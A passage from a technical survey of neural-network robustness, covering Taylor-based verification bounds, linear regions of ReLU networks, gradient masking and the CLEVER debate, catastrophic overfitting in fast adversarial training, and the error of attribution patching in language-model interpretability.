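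They first compute the range of inputs that each neuron can receive over the set, which limits its slope and its curvature. They then bound the slopes between layers. The product of the weight matrices' norms is one such bound, but it assumes that every layer stretches the same direction the most. To get a tighter bound, they split each activation function into a linear part, with half the neuron's maximum slope, and a remainder. The linear parts of successive layers combine into one matrix, whose norm is never larger than the product of the separate norms and is often smaller. They prove that the resulting bound on the slope is never worse than the product of the weight norms. Putting the limits on slope and curvature into the sum over layers gives K.

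If the set is too large for a useful bound, the method cuts it into smaller boxes and bounds each one separately. A verifier that uses only the maximum slope L can bound the change by Lε, which halves when the box's width halves, while the Taylor remainder shrinks to a quarter of its size. The Taylor bound is therefore tighter on small boxes, which in the ℓ2 norm means those with ε < 2(L − ‖g‖₂)/K. The method computes both bounds for every box and keeps the tighter one.

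Sharifi and Fazlyab tested the Taylor method on a simulated quadrotor that a small tanh network steers past two spherical obstacles. An older verifier that used only the maximum slope needed 4.89 million boxes. The Taylor method needed 0.93 million and took 43 per cent less time, although the older verifier had the advantage of slopes from a slower, more accurate procedure. With slopes from that procedure, the Taylor method needed 0.46 million boxes. In a test over ten time steps, the Taylor method proved that the quadrotor avoids both obstacles, while the older verifier reached its memory limit before it could do so.

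The quadrotor network has six inputs and 64 hidden neurons. Halving every side of a box in d dimensions makes 2^d smaller boxes, so splitting the input set works with six inputs but not with an image's 3,072. For images, K would have to be small enough without any splitting. Sharifi and Fazlyab leave adversarial robustness to future work.

### Linear regions

For ReLU networks, K is not finite at a kink. In the smoothed example network, the curvature at x = 0.1 has magnitude 2.5k, which grows without limit as softplus approaches ReLU. On either side of the kink, though, the ReLU network has zero curvature, so the linear approximation at x = 0 is exact up to x = 0.1.

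With more than one input, each linear region (where no neuron switches) is a polytope, a shape with flat sides, and each side belongs to one neuron. If neuron j receives the value z_j at x₀, the distance to its side is

|z_j| / (dual norm of the gradient of z_j)

This is the predicted distance, computed for a hidden neuron instead of the margin. The smallest such value over all neurons is the distance to the edge of the region.

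*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) compares this edge distance with the predicted distance to the decision boundary. If the boundary is nearer than the edge, the predicted distance is exactly r₀, the size of the smallest harmful change, because the network is linear throughout the ball of that radius and no other part of the boundary can be closer. If the edge is nearer, the edge distance is a lower bound on r₀.

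At x = 0 in the example network, the edge is 0.1 away and the predicted boundary is 2 away, so the theorem guarantees a radius of 0.1. At x = 0.16, the edge is 0.06 away and the predicted boundary is 0.0505 away, so the prediction is exact because the predicted boundary is closer than the edge. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. At x = 0.15, the prediction of 0.0605 is also correct, but the theorem does not prove it because the edge is only 0.05 away.

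When the edge of the linear region is too close, the search can continue on the other side. Starting from x = 0, it crosses the kink at 0.1, where the slope changes to −9.5, and finds the boundary at 0.2105. The next kink is at −1, so no unsearched region is closer than this boundary, and r₀ is 0.2105. Croce and colleagues check up to five neighbouring regions in this way, which raised the average guaranteed radius for one of their MNIST networks from 0.22 to 0.29. A method that bounds the network layer by layer reached 0.69, so a large part of the radius that can be guaranteed lies beyond the nearest few regions.

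### How large the regions are

Linear regions around real images are usually far smaller than the perturbation budget. Lee and colleagues found that each of the 10,000 MNIST test images lay in a different linear region of an ordinarily trained, fully connected network. The median ℓ2 distance from an image to the edge of its region was 0.0006, and the largest was 0.0091. Croce and colleagues use an ℓ2 budget of 0.3 for MNIST, 500 times the median.

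With regions this small, the theorem rarely shows that a predicted distance is exact. Croce and colleagues measured how often it does for ordinarily trained networks on MNIST, German traffic-sign photographs and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The highest rate was 1.12 per cent of test images, for a traffic-sign network with one hidden layer. The rate for the convolutional networks was 0.00 per cent on all three datasets.

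Training can enlarge the regions. Lee and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss that pushes every neuron towards a large |z_j| and a small gradient of z_j, because an edge is far away when both hold. At the same 98 per cent accuracy, the median distance rose to 0.0092. At 97 per cent it rose to 0.0297, about 50 times the original value but still a tenth of the budget. In that network, some regions were large enough to contain similar-looking digits of different classes, such as a 1 and a 7.

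Croce and colleagues penalise a short distance to the edge together with a short distance to the decision boundary. The effect depended heavily on the data and the type of network:

| Data | Network | Exact distance proved, ordinary training | Exact distance proved, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | one hidden layer | 0.02% | 0.20% |
| Traffic signs | one hidden layer | 1.12% | 99.97% |
| Traffic signs | convolutional | 0.00% | 0.00% |
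| Fashion-MNIST | one hidden layer | 0.37% | 11.22% |
| Fashion-MNIST | convolutional | 0.00% | 0.09% |

The traffic-sign network with one hidden layer saw its error fall from 12.27 to 11.15 per cent. But on CIFAR-10, a convolutional network trained for ℓ∞ robustness had an error of 34.61 per cent, compared with 24.63 per cent after ordinary training.

An exact value of r₀ can be used to check how close an attack comes to finding the smallest harmful change. Croce and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, then among the strongest for the ℓ2 norm, on the traffic-sign images whose r₀ they had computed. For 2,330 of these images, 18.5 per cent of the test set, the smallest harmful change the attack found was at least 10 per cent longer than r₀, and in the worst case it was 235 per cent longer. The attack also took almost ten times as long as the exact calculation.

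Large regions also help other verifiers, because they don't have to consider separate cases for a neuron that cannot switch anywhere in the ball. For an ordinary convolutional network, an exact solver took almost 2,000 minutes on 1,000 MNIST images and certified almost none of them. For networks trained with the penalty, it took 35 to 79 minutes, depending on the penalty's strength, and certified at least 99.3 per cent of the images. The penalty therefore helped even with convolutional networks, for which the theorem proves very little.

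### Counting the bends near the data

The distance to the nearest edge does not determine how many more edges lie behind it. Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020), in *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*, bound the number of regions that meet a ball by calculating how far each neuron's input can move as x ranges over the ball and counting the neurons that might switch. If C neurons might switch, the ball meets at most 2^C regions. In the example network, only the second neuron can switch within a radius of 0.2 around x = 0, so the bound is two regions, which is the true number.

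They tracked this bound while training small networks to tell 0s from 4s on MNIST images reduced to 6 × 6 pixels. As training went on, the edges of the regions moved away from the data, and the balls around more and more training images lay in a single region. Balls around training images still tended to meet more regions than balls around arbitrary points.

In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montúfar (2025) replace the count with an average density. They add a little random noise to the constant term of every neuron, which shifts the kinks slightly, and compute the average density of kinks around an input. A neuron adds to this density when z_j is close to zero relative to the noise, and it adds more if its gradient is large. In the example network at x = 0, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, the second neuron contributes about 2.4 kinks per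 unit of length and the first contributes almost none. Averaging the density over the data gives what they call the local complexity.

In 2024, researchers observed that the number of linear regions near the data drops late in training, at about the same time as adversarial robustness rises. A later paper that tried to explain this found similar behaviour in its own experiments. It also proved that local complexity, a measure of how dense the linear regions are near the data, limits how much the network's output varies over the data, up to constants. This makes a link with robustness plausible, but local complexity is an average over all inputs, so the output can still change sharply near a particular image when the average is low.

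### Measuring the remainder directly

The gradient can change considerably without changing the predicted class. Lee and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on photographs of 299 × 299 pixels, with and without their penalty. Finding the exact distance to the edge of a linear region took too much computation, so they searched an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/256 around each image for the point where the gradient differed most from the gradient at the image itself. The penalty reduced the median of this largest difference by only about 6 per cent, far less than the gain in region size on MNIST. Even at these points, the predicted class changed for only 42 of 1,024 images in the network trained without the penalty and 40 in the network trained with it.

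Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, therefore measure the remainder itself. Their local linearity measure is the largest error of the linear approximation anywhere in the ball:

γ(ε) = the maximum of |R(δ)| over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Some methods compute γ for the training loss and penalise it during training, and some fast adversarial training methods use similar penalties. For the margin of the example network at x = 0, γ is 0 at ε = 0.1, 1 at ε = 0.2 and 2 at ε = 0.3.

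With B = γ(ε), the condition for a ball guarantee becomes 1 − 0.5ε − 10(ε − 0.1) > 0, which holds for any ε below 0.1905. The true limit is 0.2105. The condition gives a smaller limit because it adds the gradient term's worst case, which is on the left, to the remainder's worst case, which is on the right.

The guarantee also depends on knowing the true maximum γ. A search for the worst δ can miss it, just as an attack can, and so underestimate γ.

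## When gradients hide a failure

Most searches for a harmful perturbation follow the gradient. In some networks, harmful perturbations exist within the budget, but the gradients are too small or misdirected for the search to find them. Researchers call this gradient masking. The example network is a simple case, because a search that follows its slope at x = 0 moves away from the cliff.

Masking does not make a network robust. Gomes (2022) points out in *Measuring the False Sense of Security* that robustness requires the decision boundary to move away from the input. In a masked network, the boundary can be as close as before, and only the gradient that should lead to it has changed.

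A defence can mask gradients in several ways. It can round the pixel values before they enter the network, and a rounding function has a slope of zero almost everywhere. It can push the final probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient of the loss vanishes. Training can also bend the loss around each image so that the gradient there points in a direction that is useless to an attacker. Attackers who suspect masking can respectively ignore the rounding when they compute the gradient, attack the scores instead of the probabilities, or start from a random point near the image.

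### Sampling gradients across the ball

A gradient describes the network at one point, so an obvious improvement is to compute gradients at many points of the ball. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a robustness score called CLEVER based on this idea.

The score rests on the Lipschitz constant of the margin, which is the smallest number L such that the margin changes by at most L times the change of the input. Over a ball of radius R, L is the largest dual norm that the gradient reaches anywhere in the ball. The margin cannot fall faster than L per unit of distance, so no harmful change exists within

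min( f(x₀)/L , R )

The cap at R is needed because L applies only to inputs inside the ball. The guarantee, like the predicted distance, must be calculated separately for each rival class. Weng and colleagues proved that it also holds for ReLU networks, which have no gradient at their kinks, if one-sided slopes replace the gradient.

For the example network with R = 0.3, the steepest slope is 9.5, so the guaranteed radius is 1/9.5, or about 0.105. That is half the true distance of 0.2105, because the formula applies the steepest slope from x = 0 onward.

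This much is a theorem, but it needs the true L, and finding the largest gradient in a ball is itself a hard search. CLEVER estimates L instead:

1. Draw a batch of random points in the ball and compute the dual norm of the gradient at each.
2. Keep the largest value in the batch.
3. Repeat for many batches.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the batch maxima and take its upper endpoint as the estimate of L.
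5. Divide the margin by this estimate and cap the result at R.

The fit in step 4 comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws approximately follows one of three families of distributions. Only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper endpoint. Its cumulative distribution is exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for values y below a, where a is the endpoint. The estimate of a can therefore lie somewhat above the largest gradient in the sample, as it should if the sample came close to the maximum without reaching it.

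CLEVER works well on the example network. The steep piece covers a third of the ball of radius 0.3, so a batch of 200 points has about a 1 in 10³⁵ chance of missing it. The score is 0.105, whereas the distance predicted from the gradient at x = 0 was 2. CLEVER also scales to ImageNet classifiers, which were far too large for the verifiers of the time, and Weng and colleagues found that its scores agreed with the perturbation sizes that strong attacks needed.

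### Goodfellow's staircase

Goodfellow objected that an estimate of a bound is not a bound, and he constructed a function on which the estimate fails completely. Take any vulnerable network g and round its input up to the next of c levels per unit:

f(x) = g(h(x)), where h(x) = ceil(cx)/c

The function h is a staircase, flat except at its jumps. A random point lands exactly on a jump with probability zero, so every gradient in the sample is zero and CLEVER treats the network as constant.

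Suppose we put a staircase function in front of the example network that rounds each input up to the next tenth. At x = 0 the margin is still 1. An input just above 0.2 rounds up to 0.3, where the margin is −0.85, so the decision changes at a distance of about 0.2. But the estimate of L is zero, so the score equals the cap R, whatever R we choose. With 255 levels, the staircase would hardly affect an image classifier's ordinary behaviour, since image files already store brightness in whole steps.

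The theorem behind CLEVER excludes functions with jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp. The function is then Lipschitz continuous, L is finite, and the theorem applies. If the ramps cover 0.01 per cent of the inputs, the chance that 1,000 samples all miss them is 0.9999 to the power 1,000, or about 90 per cent. On the ramps, the slope is 10,000 times what it would be without the staircase.

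That calculation is for an input of one number. In a CIFAR-10 image, each of the 3,072 numbers passes through its own staircase, and a sample reveals a slope if any of them lands on a ramp. With ramps of the same relative width, about a quarter of the samples would reveal a slope. To keep the slopes as well hidden as before, the ramps would have to be about 3,000 times narrower. Such ramps are mathematically possible, but at 255 levels they are narrower than the gaps between most of the numbers that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can represent.

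Goodfellow also pointed out that finite precision on a computer turns every non-constant function into a step function, so no real program strictly meets the theorem's condition. This is usually harmless, but a saturated neuron can have a slope so small that the computer rounds it to zero, which makes the network look flat where it isn't. CLEVER does not detect this, so a user cannot tell from a good score whether the network is robust or its gradients are masked.

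### The reply

Weng, Zhang and colleagues answered in a second paper, *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). The paper describes CLEVER as a tool for a network's designers, who know whether the network contains a staircase and can allow for it. Since h(x) is close to x, they can treat the staircase as the identity in the backward pass and use the gradient of g at h(x). Attackers already used this method, called backward pass differentiable approximation. The paper adds that CLEVER works with scores instead of probabilities, which avoids saturation in the last layer, and that sampling many points in the ball should escape a small region of masked gradients around the image.

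They tested the trick on a 121-layer network for ImageNet, with 100 images and 200 batches of 1,024 points each. They placed either JPEG compression or a staircase in front of the network; the staircase cut each colour from 8 bits to 3. The average ℓ2 score against the runner-up class was 0.142 without either transformation, 0.102 with the staircase and 0.115 with compression, so neither made the network look more robust. A strong attack on the original network needed an average change of 0.206.

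The paper also introduced a version of the score that samples the curvature and uses the largest sampled value in the radius formula from Taylor's theorem. This version averaged 0.051 on a tanh network for CIFAR-10, with the least likely class as the target, compared with 0.057 for the original version and 0.310 for the attack.

On the rounded example network, the trick restores an L of 9.5 and a score of 0.105 at x = 0, which is safely below the true 0.2. But the score still isn't a guarantee. At x = 0.2 the margin is 0.1, so the score is 0.1/9.5 ≈ 0.01, yet even the smallest move to the right makes the input round up to 0.3, which changes the decision. Rounding can move an input up to one level further than the attacker did, and the corrected gradient doesn't account for this.

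The reply answers Goodfellow's original example, in which a designer can see the staircase and remove it from the backward pass. Goodfellow had acknowledged that a user who knows of the problem might fix it this way. But the version with ramps needs no non-differentiable step. Backpropagation returns the true gradient at every sampled point, and the sample is still misleading. The scores were smaller than the perturbations found by the attack, as any valid lower bound must be, but this is weak evidence that they are valid. The attack may have overestimated r₀, so a score can be smaller than the attack's perturbation and still be larger than r₀. A proof needs a value of L that is certain not to be too small, which methods based on sound Lipschitz bounds compute from the weights.

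### Projected gradient descent and restarts

An attack can also look at more of the ball. Instead of the single large step of FGSM, projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several small steps and computes a new gradient after each. In the ℓ∞ norm, the update is

δ ← clip( δ + γ · sign(gradient of the loss at x₀ + δ) )

where γ is the step size and clip returns any entry that has left the range from −ε to ε to the nearest end of that range. PGD can follow a loss surface that curves, which a single step cannot.

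More steps do not help PGD in the example network at a budget of 0.3. From x = 0, it ends at −0.3, as FGSM did, whether it takes ten steps or a thousand. A different starting point can help. From any point to the right of 0.1, the slope is −9.5, so PGD moves right to 0.3, where the margin is −0.85. These starting points cover a width of 0.2 in a ball 0.6 wide, so a random start finds the failure one time in three.

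Random restarts repeat the attack from new starting points and keep the worst result. In this case, the probability that ten restarts all miss is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7 per cent. The gradient is still worth using, because a random guess without any steps would find a harmful input only 15 per cent of the time.

PGD is also the standard tool for adversarial training, which replaces each training image with the worst version an attack can find and then adjusts the weights to classify that version correctly. With ten attack steps per batch, this takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary training. Fast adversarial training uses a single step, usually FGSM with or without a random start, and works at first but then suddenly fails.

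### Catastrophic overfitting

During fast adversarial training, a network can lose nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks within one epoch (one pass through the training images) while still resisting the single-step attack, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. Gomes tested a network in this state on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation size of 8/255. It correctly classified 78 per cent of unaltered images, 73 per cent under the single-step attack FGSM and none under the multi-step attack PGD. Another network, trained at 16/255, correctly classified 71 per cent of unaltered images but 88.5 per cent under FGSM at the same size, so the attack made the images easier for it to classify.

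A recent preprint follows the collapse in unusual detail. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10 against plain FGSM at 8/255 and saved the weights every 100 batches. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 in each of three runs. These are the measurements from the last healthy checkpoint and the next one, 100 batches later:

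| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The cosine is 1 when both attacks change the image in the same direction and 0 when the directions are perpendicular. It had fallen to 0, so the training attack no longer changed images in the direction in which the network was vulnerable. The network was in effect training on images with harmless changes, which also explains why its ordinary accuracy improved.

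A weak multi-step attack does not reveal the problem. Pan found that accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86 per cent during the collapse, so anyone relying on that attack would have concluded that training was going well.

The collapse has a short warning period. When Pan measured every 50 batches, the cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before accuracy under the ten-step attack dropped. Measuring once per epoch misses this warning. The images with the smallest margins failed first, and images failed in a similar order in a second, independently trained network.

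Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, took a network that had collapsed during training at 8/255 and ran FGSM on it with many step lengths. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but remained high at 6/255, so a shorter step in the same direction did more damage than a longer one. Training had made the network safe near the points where the attack landed, but left it vulnerable at some points between there and the original image. Gomes found the same pattern in the loss, which rose steeply close to the image and then fell again farther along the gradient.

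### Rival explanations

Researchers disagree about the cause. The most common explanation is a loss of local linearity. Once the loss is no longer close to linear, FGSM fails to find the worst point of the ball, so the network trains on the wrong points. Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, note that the loss stays close to linear under multi-step training but loses this property under single-step training. The timing in one run by Teymourian and colleagues also fits this explanation. The gradients at the start and end of the attack step began to diverge at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. However, *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) found in experiments with a simple network that high local linearity may be enough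 to prevent the collapse but is not necessary.

Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, attributes the collapse to abnormal adversarial examples. These are attacked images with a lower loss than the originals, even though the attack is meant to raise the loss. Training on them distorts the decision boundary, and the distorted boundary produces more of them. Lin showed that suppressing them can prevent the collapse. But in the run by Teymourian and colleagues, the share of abnormal examples rose later than the disagreement between gradients, which suggests that they worsen the distortion but don't start it.

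A third explanation starts from the observation that the collapse is common in ℓ∞ training and rare in ℓ2 training. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, attribute this to gradients concentrated in a few inputs. They measure the concentration with a participation ratio,

PR₁ = (‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂)²

which is 1 if a single input has all the gradient and d if all d inputs have equal shares. The cosine between the gradient and the FGSM step is √(PR₁/d). If 100 of the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image carry almost the whole gradient, the cosine is only about 0.18, because FGSM also moves the other 2,972 inputs by the full budget. Mehouachi and Jabari found that the ratio dropped sharply as the collapse began. Their remedy chooses a norm between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ for each image, closer to ℓ2 when the gradient is concentrated.

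Pan's own explanation is that the weights drift into the collapsed state because the training loss hardly changes in that direction, so training does not push them back. He kept a running average of the weights during training, and the averaged network still had 44 to 46 per cent accuracy under the ten-step attack when the current one collapsed. He then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5 per cent along that line, while accuracy under the ten-step attack lost 69 to 77 per cent of its value.

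The measurement is striking, but the remedy that follows from it fails on plain FGSM training, the kind Pan examined. Resetting the weights to their average does not help there because the average eventually drifts too. Pan argues that averaging cancels the drift, but this assumes that the drift has no preferred direction, which he accepts is false for plain FGSM. His theoretical statements are informal, and the detailed measurements come from a few runs.

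These explanations may well be compatible, because Pan describes why training does not correct the collapse, while the other three describe what goes wrong with the attack. A remedy's success is only weak evidence for one explanation over the others, since penalising nonlinearity, suppressing abnormal examples, changing the norm and resetting the weights have each prevented the collapse in some experiments.

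### AutoAttack and what a failed attack leaves open

A comparison of remedies needs an attack that masked gradients are unlikely to fool. Gomes lists several warning signs of masking. Attacks without access to gradients do better than attacks that have it, a larger budget does not lower accuracy, an attack with no budget limit still fails on some images, or a single step does far worse than many. The four attacks in AutoAttack guard against masking in different ways:

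- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, so that a badly chosen step cannot spoil the result
- a second version that aims at particular wrong classes and uses differences between scores, which remain informative when the probabilities saturate
- FAB, which looks for the nearest decision boundary in much the same way as *DeepFool*
- Square, which changes random square patches, keeps the changes that help and never uses a gradient

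The combination makes a large difference on masked networks. One of Pan's collapsed networks classified 92.58 per cent of unaltered images correctly, 25.62 per cent under PGD with 50 steps and 7.57 per cent under AutoAttack. Gomes found similar gaps in published defences. A method called Adversarial Interpolation had 73.5 per cent accuracy under 25-step PGD and 73 per cent under an attack without gradients, but 39 per cent under AutoAttack. Here even the comparison with a gradient-free attack had given no warning. (Gomes's percentages move in steps of half a point, which suggests a test set of only a few hundred images.)

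An image may still have a harmful perturbation even if AutoAttack fails to find one. For example, a network with three neurons can have a margin of 1 everywhere except in one narrow, V-shaped notch, where it falls to −1. Every gradient outside the notch is zero, so PGD has no direction to follow and succeeds only if it starts inside. If the notch covers 0.01 per cent of the ball, a thousand restarts will all miss it about 90 per cent of the time, just as CLEVER's samples missed the ramps. A search without gradients has the same difficulty, because the margin is the same at every point outside the notch. But the network has only four linear pieces, so a verifier that checks each one finds the failure immediately.

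More steps, restarts and kinds of attack increase the number of points checked, but that number remains finite. A failed attack is good evidence of robustness only if the attack would probably have found a failure that existed. Nobody knows how likely that is for a real network. In the example network, we could calculate the probability as one in three only because we had already drawn the graph.

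### The remedies compared

The simplest remedies add noise. FGSM-RS starts the single step from a random point in the ball, and N-FGSM uses stronger noise and no longer clips the result back into the ball. GradAlign penalizes differences in gradient direction within the ball, but computing the penalty requires differentiating a gradient, which slows training considerably.

ELLE, the method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, measures linearity without that extra cost. It draws two random points a and b in the ball and a random fraction t, and takes the point between them, m = (1 − t)a + tb. The penalty is

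λ [ loss(m) − (1 − t) loss(a) − t loss(b) ]²

where λ sets its strength. It is zero if the loss is linear between a and b. To try it on the example network, we can use the margin in place of the loss. With a = 0, b = 0.3 and t = 0.5, the margin at the midpoint is 0.575 and the average of the endpoints is 0.075, so the penalty is 0.25λ. It is positive only if a and b lie on opposite sides of the kink at 0.1, which happens for 44 per cent of random pairs at this budget. Like CLEVER, ELLE relies on a sample and can miss a narrow bend.

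Pan compared his method with the published results of a benchmark that trains every method under the same protocol. The figures are average accuracies under AutoAttack at 8/255, in per cent:

| Method | What it changes | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | nothing | 37.28 | 16.62 | 14.87 |
| FGSM-RS | random start | 43.09 | 21.42 | 16.33 |
| N-FGSM | stronger noise, no clipping | 47.77 | 24.86 | 18.79 |
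| GradAlign | aligns gradients in the ball | 47.99 | 25.37 | 17.87 |
| ELLE | penalises nonlinearity | 32.46 | 21.21 | 18.81 |
| N-AAER | suppresses abnormal examples | 47.38 | 22.74 | 8.74 |
| NuAT | keeps clean and attacked scores close | 50.10 | 14.41 | 10.20 |
| Pan's method | also resets weights to their average | 50.45 | 27.15 | 20.47 |
| Multi-step PGD with averaged weights | slower reference method | 50.49 | 26.90 | 19.77 |

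Plain FGSM scores above zero because the benchmark keeps the best checkpoint from each run, which usually dates from before the collapse. ELLE's CIFAR-10 score is an average over runs with a standard deviation of 25 points, so some runs evidently collapsed and others did not. In the same benchmark, Mehouachi and Jabari report 49.62 per cent on CIFAR-10 for their adaptive norm, combined with a noisy start and a term that keeps predictions consistent.

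Pan's method uses two penalties on the difference between clean and attacked scores, and a guard that resets the weights to their average when accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the guard and none of four collapsed with it, although Pan calculates that four successes are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53 per cent. The guard never activated on the other two datasets, so the gains there come from the penalties. The leading methods on CIFAR-10 are within half a point of one another, and Pan co-authored the benchmark.

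A remedy that works on these datasets can fail on others. On PathMNIST, a collection of tissue images, accuracy under AutoAttack fell below 2 per cent for both N-FGSM and AAER, the method that suppresses abnormal examples, though they still classified 75 and 81 per cent of the unaltered images correctly. SORA, a method by Teymourian and colleagues, reached 35.54 per cent under the same attack with fixed settings. It shortens the attack step when the gradient changes along it, and varies the step at random from one input to the next.

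## First-order estimates inside language models

An attack changes a network's input, but researchers studying how a language model works keep the text fixed and change the model's activations, the numbers that its internal parts pass to one another. They often use a gradient to predict the effect, and the prediction can fail for the same reasons as in an image classifier. But they already know which change they want to make, so they don't have to search a ball of possible changes for the worst one, and they can check any single prediction by making the change.

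A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Most language models are transformers, which keep a long vector called the residual stream at each position in the text. Every layer adds to this vector. Attention heads bring in information from other positions, while neurons work on one position at a time.

### Replacing one activation

Take the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary". To find out which attention heads produce this answer, researchers write a second prompt with the names swapped. They then run the model on one prompt but replace the activation of a single head with the value it had on the other. This is activation patching. If M is a score such as the log-probability of the right answer, a is the head's original activation and a + δ is the replacement, the effect of the head is

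Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Every component needs its own run. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, has 1,024 attention heads and about 459,000 neurons, so testing them all on a single prompt takes hundreds of thousands of runs.

Attribution patching estimates the effect from the gradient g of M at a:

Δ̂ = g · δ

One backward pass gives the gradients for all components, so estimating every component's effect takes about as much compute as a few runs of the model. Each estimate is a first-order sensitivity, taken with respect to an activation instead of the input.

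### The error of the estimate

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, derive the error from Taylor's theorem. Let φ(t) = M(a + tδ), so that t = 0 is the original activation and t = 1 is the replacement. The true effect is φ(1) − φ(0), the estimate is φ′(0), and the difference between them is

Δ − Δ̂ = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) φ″(t) dt

Here φ″(t) = δᵀH(a + tδ)δ, where H is the Hessian of M. This is the curvature of the score along the line from a to a + δ. If it stayed at its starting value, the integral would be half that value. Any change in curvature along the way goes into a second term, Φ:

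Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ, with |Φ| ≤ L₃‖δ‖³/6

The bound on Φ holds if the Hessian changes by at most L₃ per unit of distance along the line. The factor 1/6 is the integral of t(1 − t) from 0 to 1. For a small patch, the cubic term Φ is much smaller than the first term. The first term can be computed directly because a patch has only one direction, whereas the curvature bound K for a ball has to cover every direction.

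Zhang and Wang use this first term in two ways. They divide its size by the size of the estimate:

R̃ = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

They call this the reliability score, though a high value means the estimate is unreliable. They also add the term to the estimate as a correction, which leaves only Φ as the error. Neither use requires computing the full matrix H of second derivatives. The dot product of the gradient and δ is a single number, and a second backward pass differentiates it to give Hδ. Taking the dot product with δ again gives δᵀHδ.

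If δ is large, Φ can be larger than the term that the correction removes. The remedy is to split the patch into K equal steps and compute the gradient and curvature afresh at the start of each one, at a_k = a + kδ/K:

Δ̂_K = the sum over k = 0, …, K − 1 of [ g(a_k)·δ/K + ½ δᵀH(a_k)δ/K² ]

Each of the K steps has a cubic term of at most L₃(‖δ‖/K)³/6, so the total is at most L₃‖δ‖³/(6K²). Using five steps instead of one takes five times as much computation and makes the bound 25 times smaller.

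The smoothed example network shows the difference. Suppose x is an activation and we patch it from 0 to 0.3, which takes it over the cliff:

| Method | Estimated change of f |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | +0.130 |
| One-step correction | −0.020 |
| Five-step correction | −1.847 |
| True change | −1.849 |

The reliability score is 1.15, a clear warning, although the true error is about 15 times the estimate. With sharp ReLU neurons, the second derivative at 0 is zero, so the score would also be zero and the one-step correction would change nothing. Most of the models Zhang and Wang tested have smooth activation functions, for which the derivation is valid.

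The error bound depends on L₃, which nobody knows for a real model. Zhang and Wang estimated it by probing the Hessian at three points along each patch. Their bound held in 82 per cent of cases in GPT-2 and 95 per cent in Gemma-2-2B. A true bound would hold in every case, but an L₃ estimated from three samples can be too small, as can the Lipschitz constant that CLEVER estimates from sampled gradients.

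The score is a useful but imprecise screening test. Among 3,600 heads and neurons of Pythia-410M, 89 per cent of the estimates that were wrong by more than half had scores above 0.3, but 64 per cent of the components above that threshold were false alarms. That many false alarms is acceptable if the next step is only a second backward pass. On GPT-2, correcting only the components with scores above 0.1 gave 97 per cent of the improvement from correcting every component, with 28 per cent of the computation.

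### Curvature from later layers

Some earlier remedies for attribution patching account only for the nonlinearity of the patched component, which for a neuron means the second derivative u″ of its output u with respect to its input. They miss the curvature that the layers above contribute to the score. In three model families, Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the neuron's own, and that the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting with the neuron's curvature alone produced errors above 750 per cent, worse than no correction.

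The comparison is a little unfair because the correction, as described, is ½u″δ², which also leaves out the slope of the score with respect to the neuron's output. Some of its error therefore comes from incorrect scaling. The low correlation is better evidence that curvature at the patched neuron does not predict the error.

### Where the correction helps

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on five model families with between 124 million and 9 billion parameters. The tasks were the Mary and John prompts, prompts in which a war must end in a later year than it began, and factual prompts. The figures below are errors on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

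| Model | Task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | years | 19.51 | 7.75 | 6.51 |
| GPT-2 | names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| Pythia-410M | names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 |
| Gemma-2-9B | facts | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 |
| Pythia-410M | facts | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 |

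The best result on Llama is an 82 per cent reduction, from 19.78 to 3.54. On Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error on the names task because the patch was too large for one quadratic approximation. Using five steps fixed this, but the result was only slightly better than plain attribution patching.

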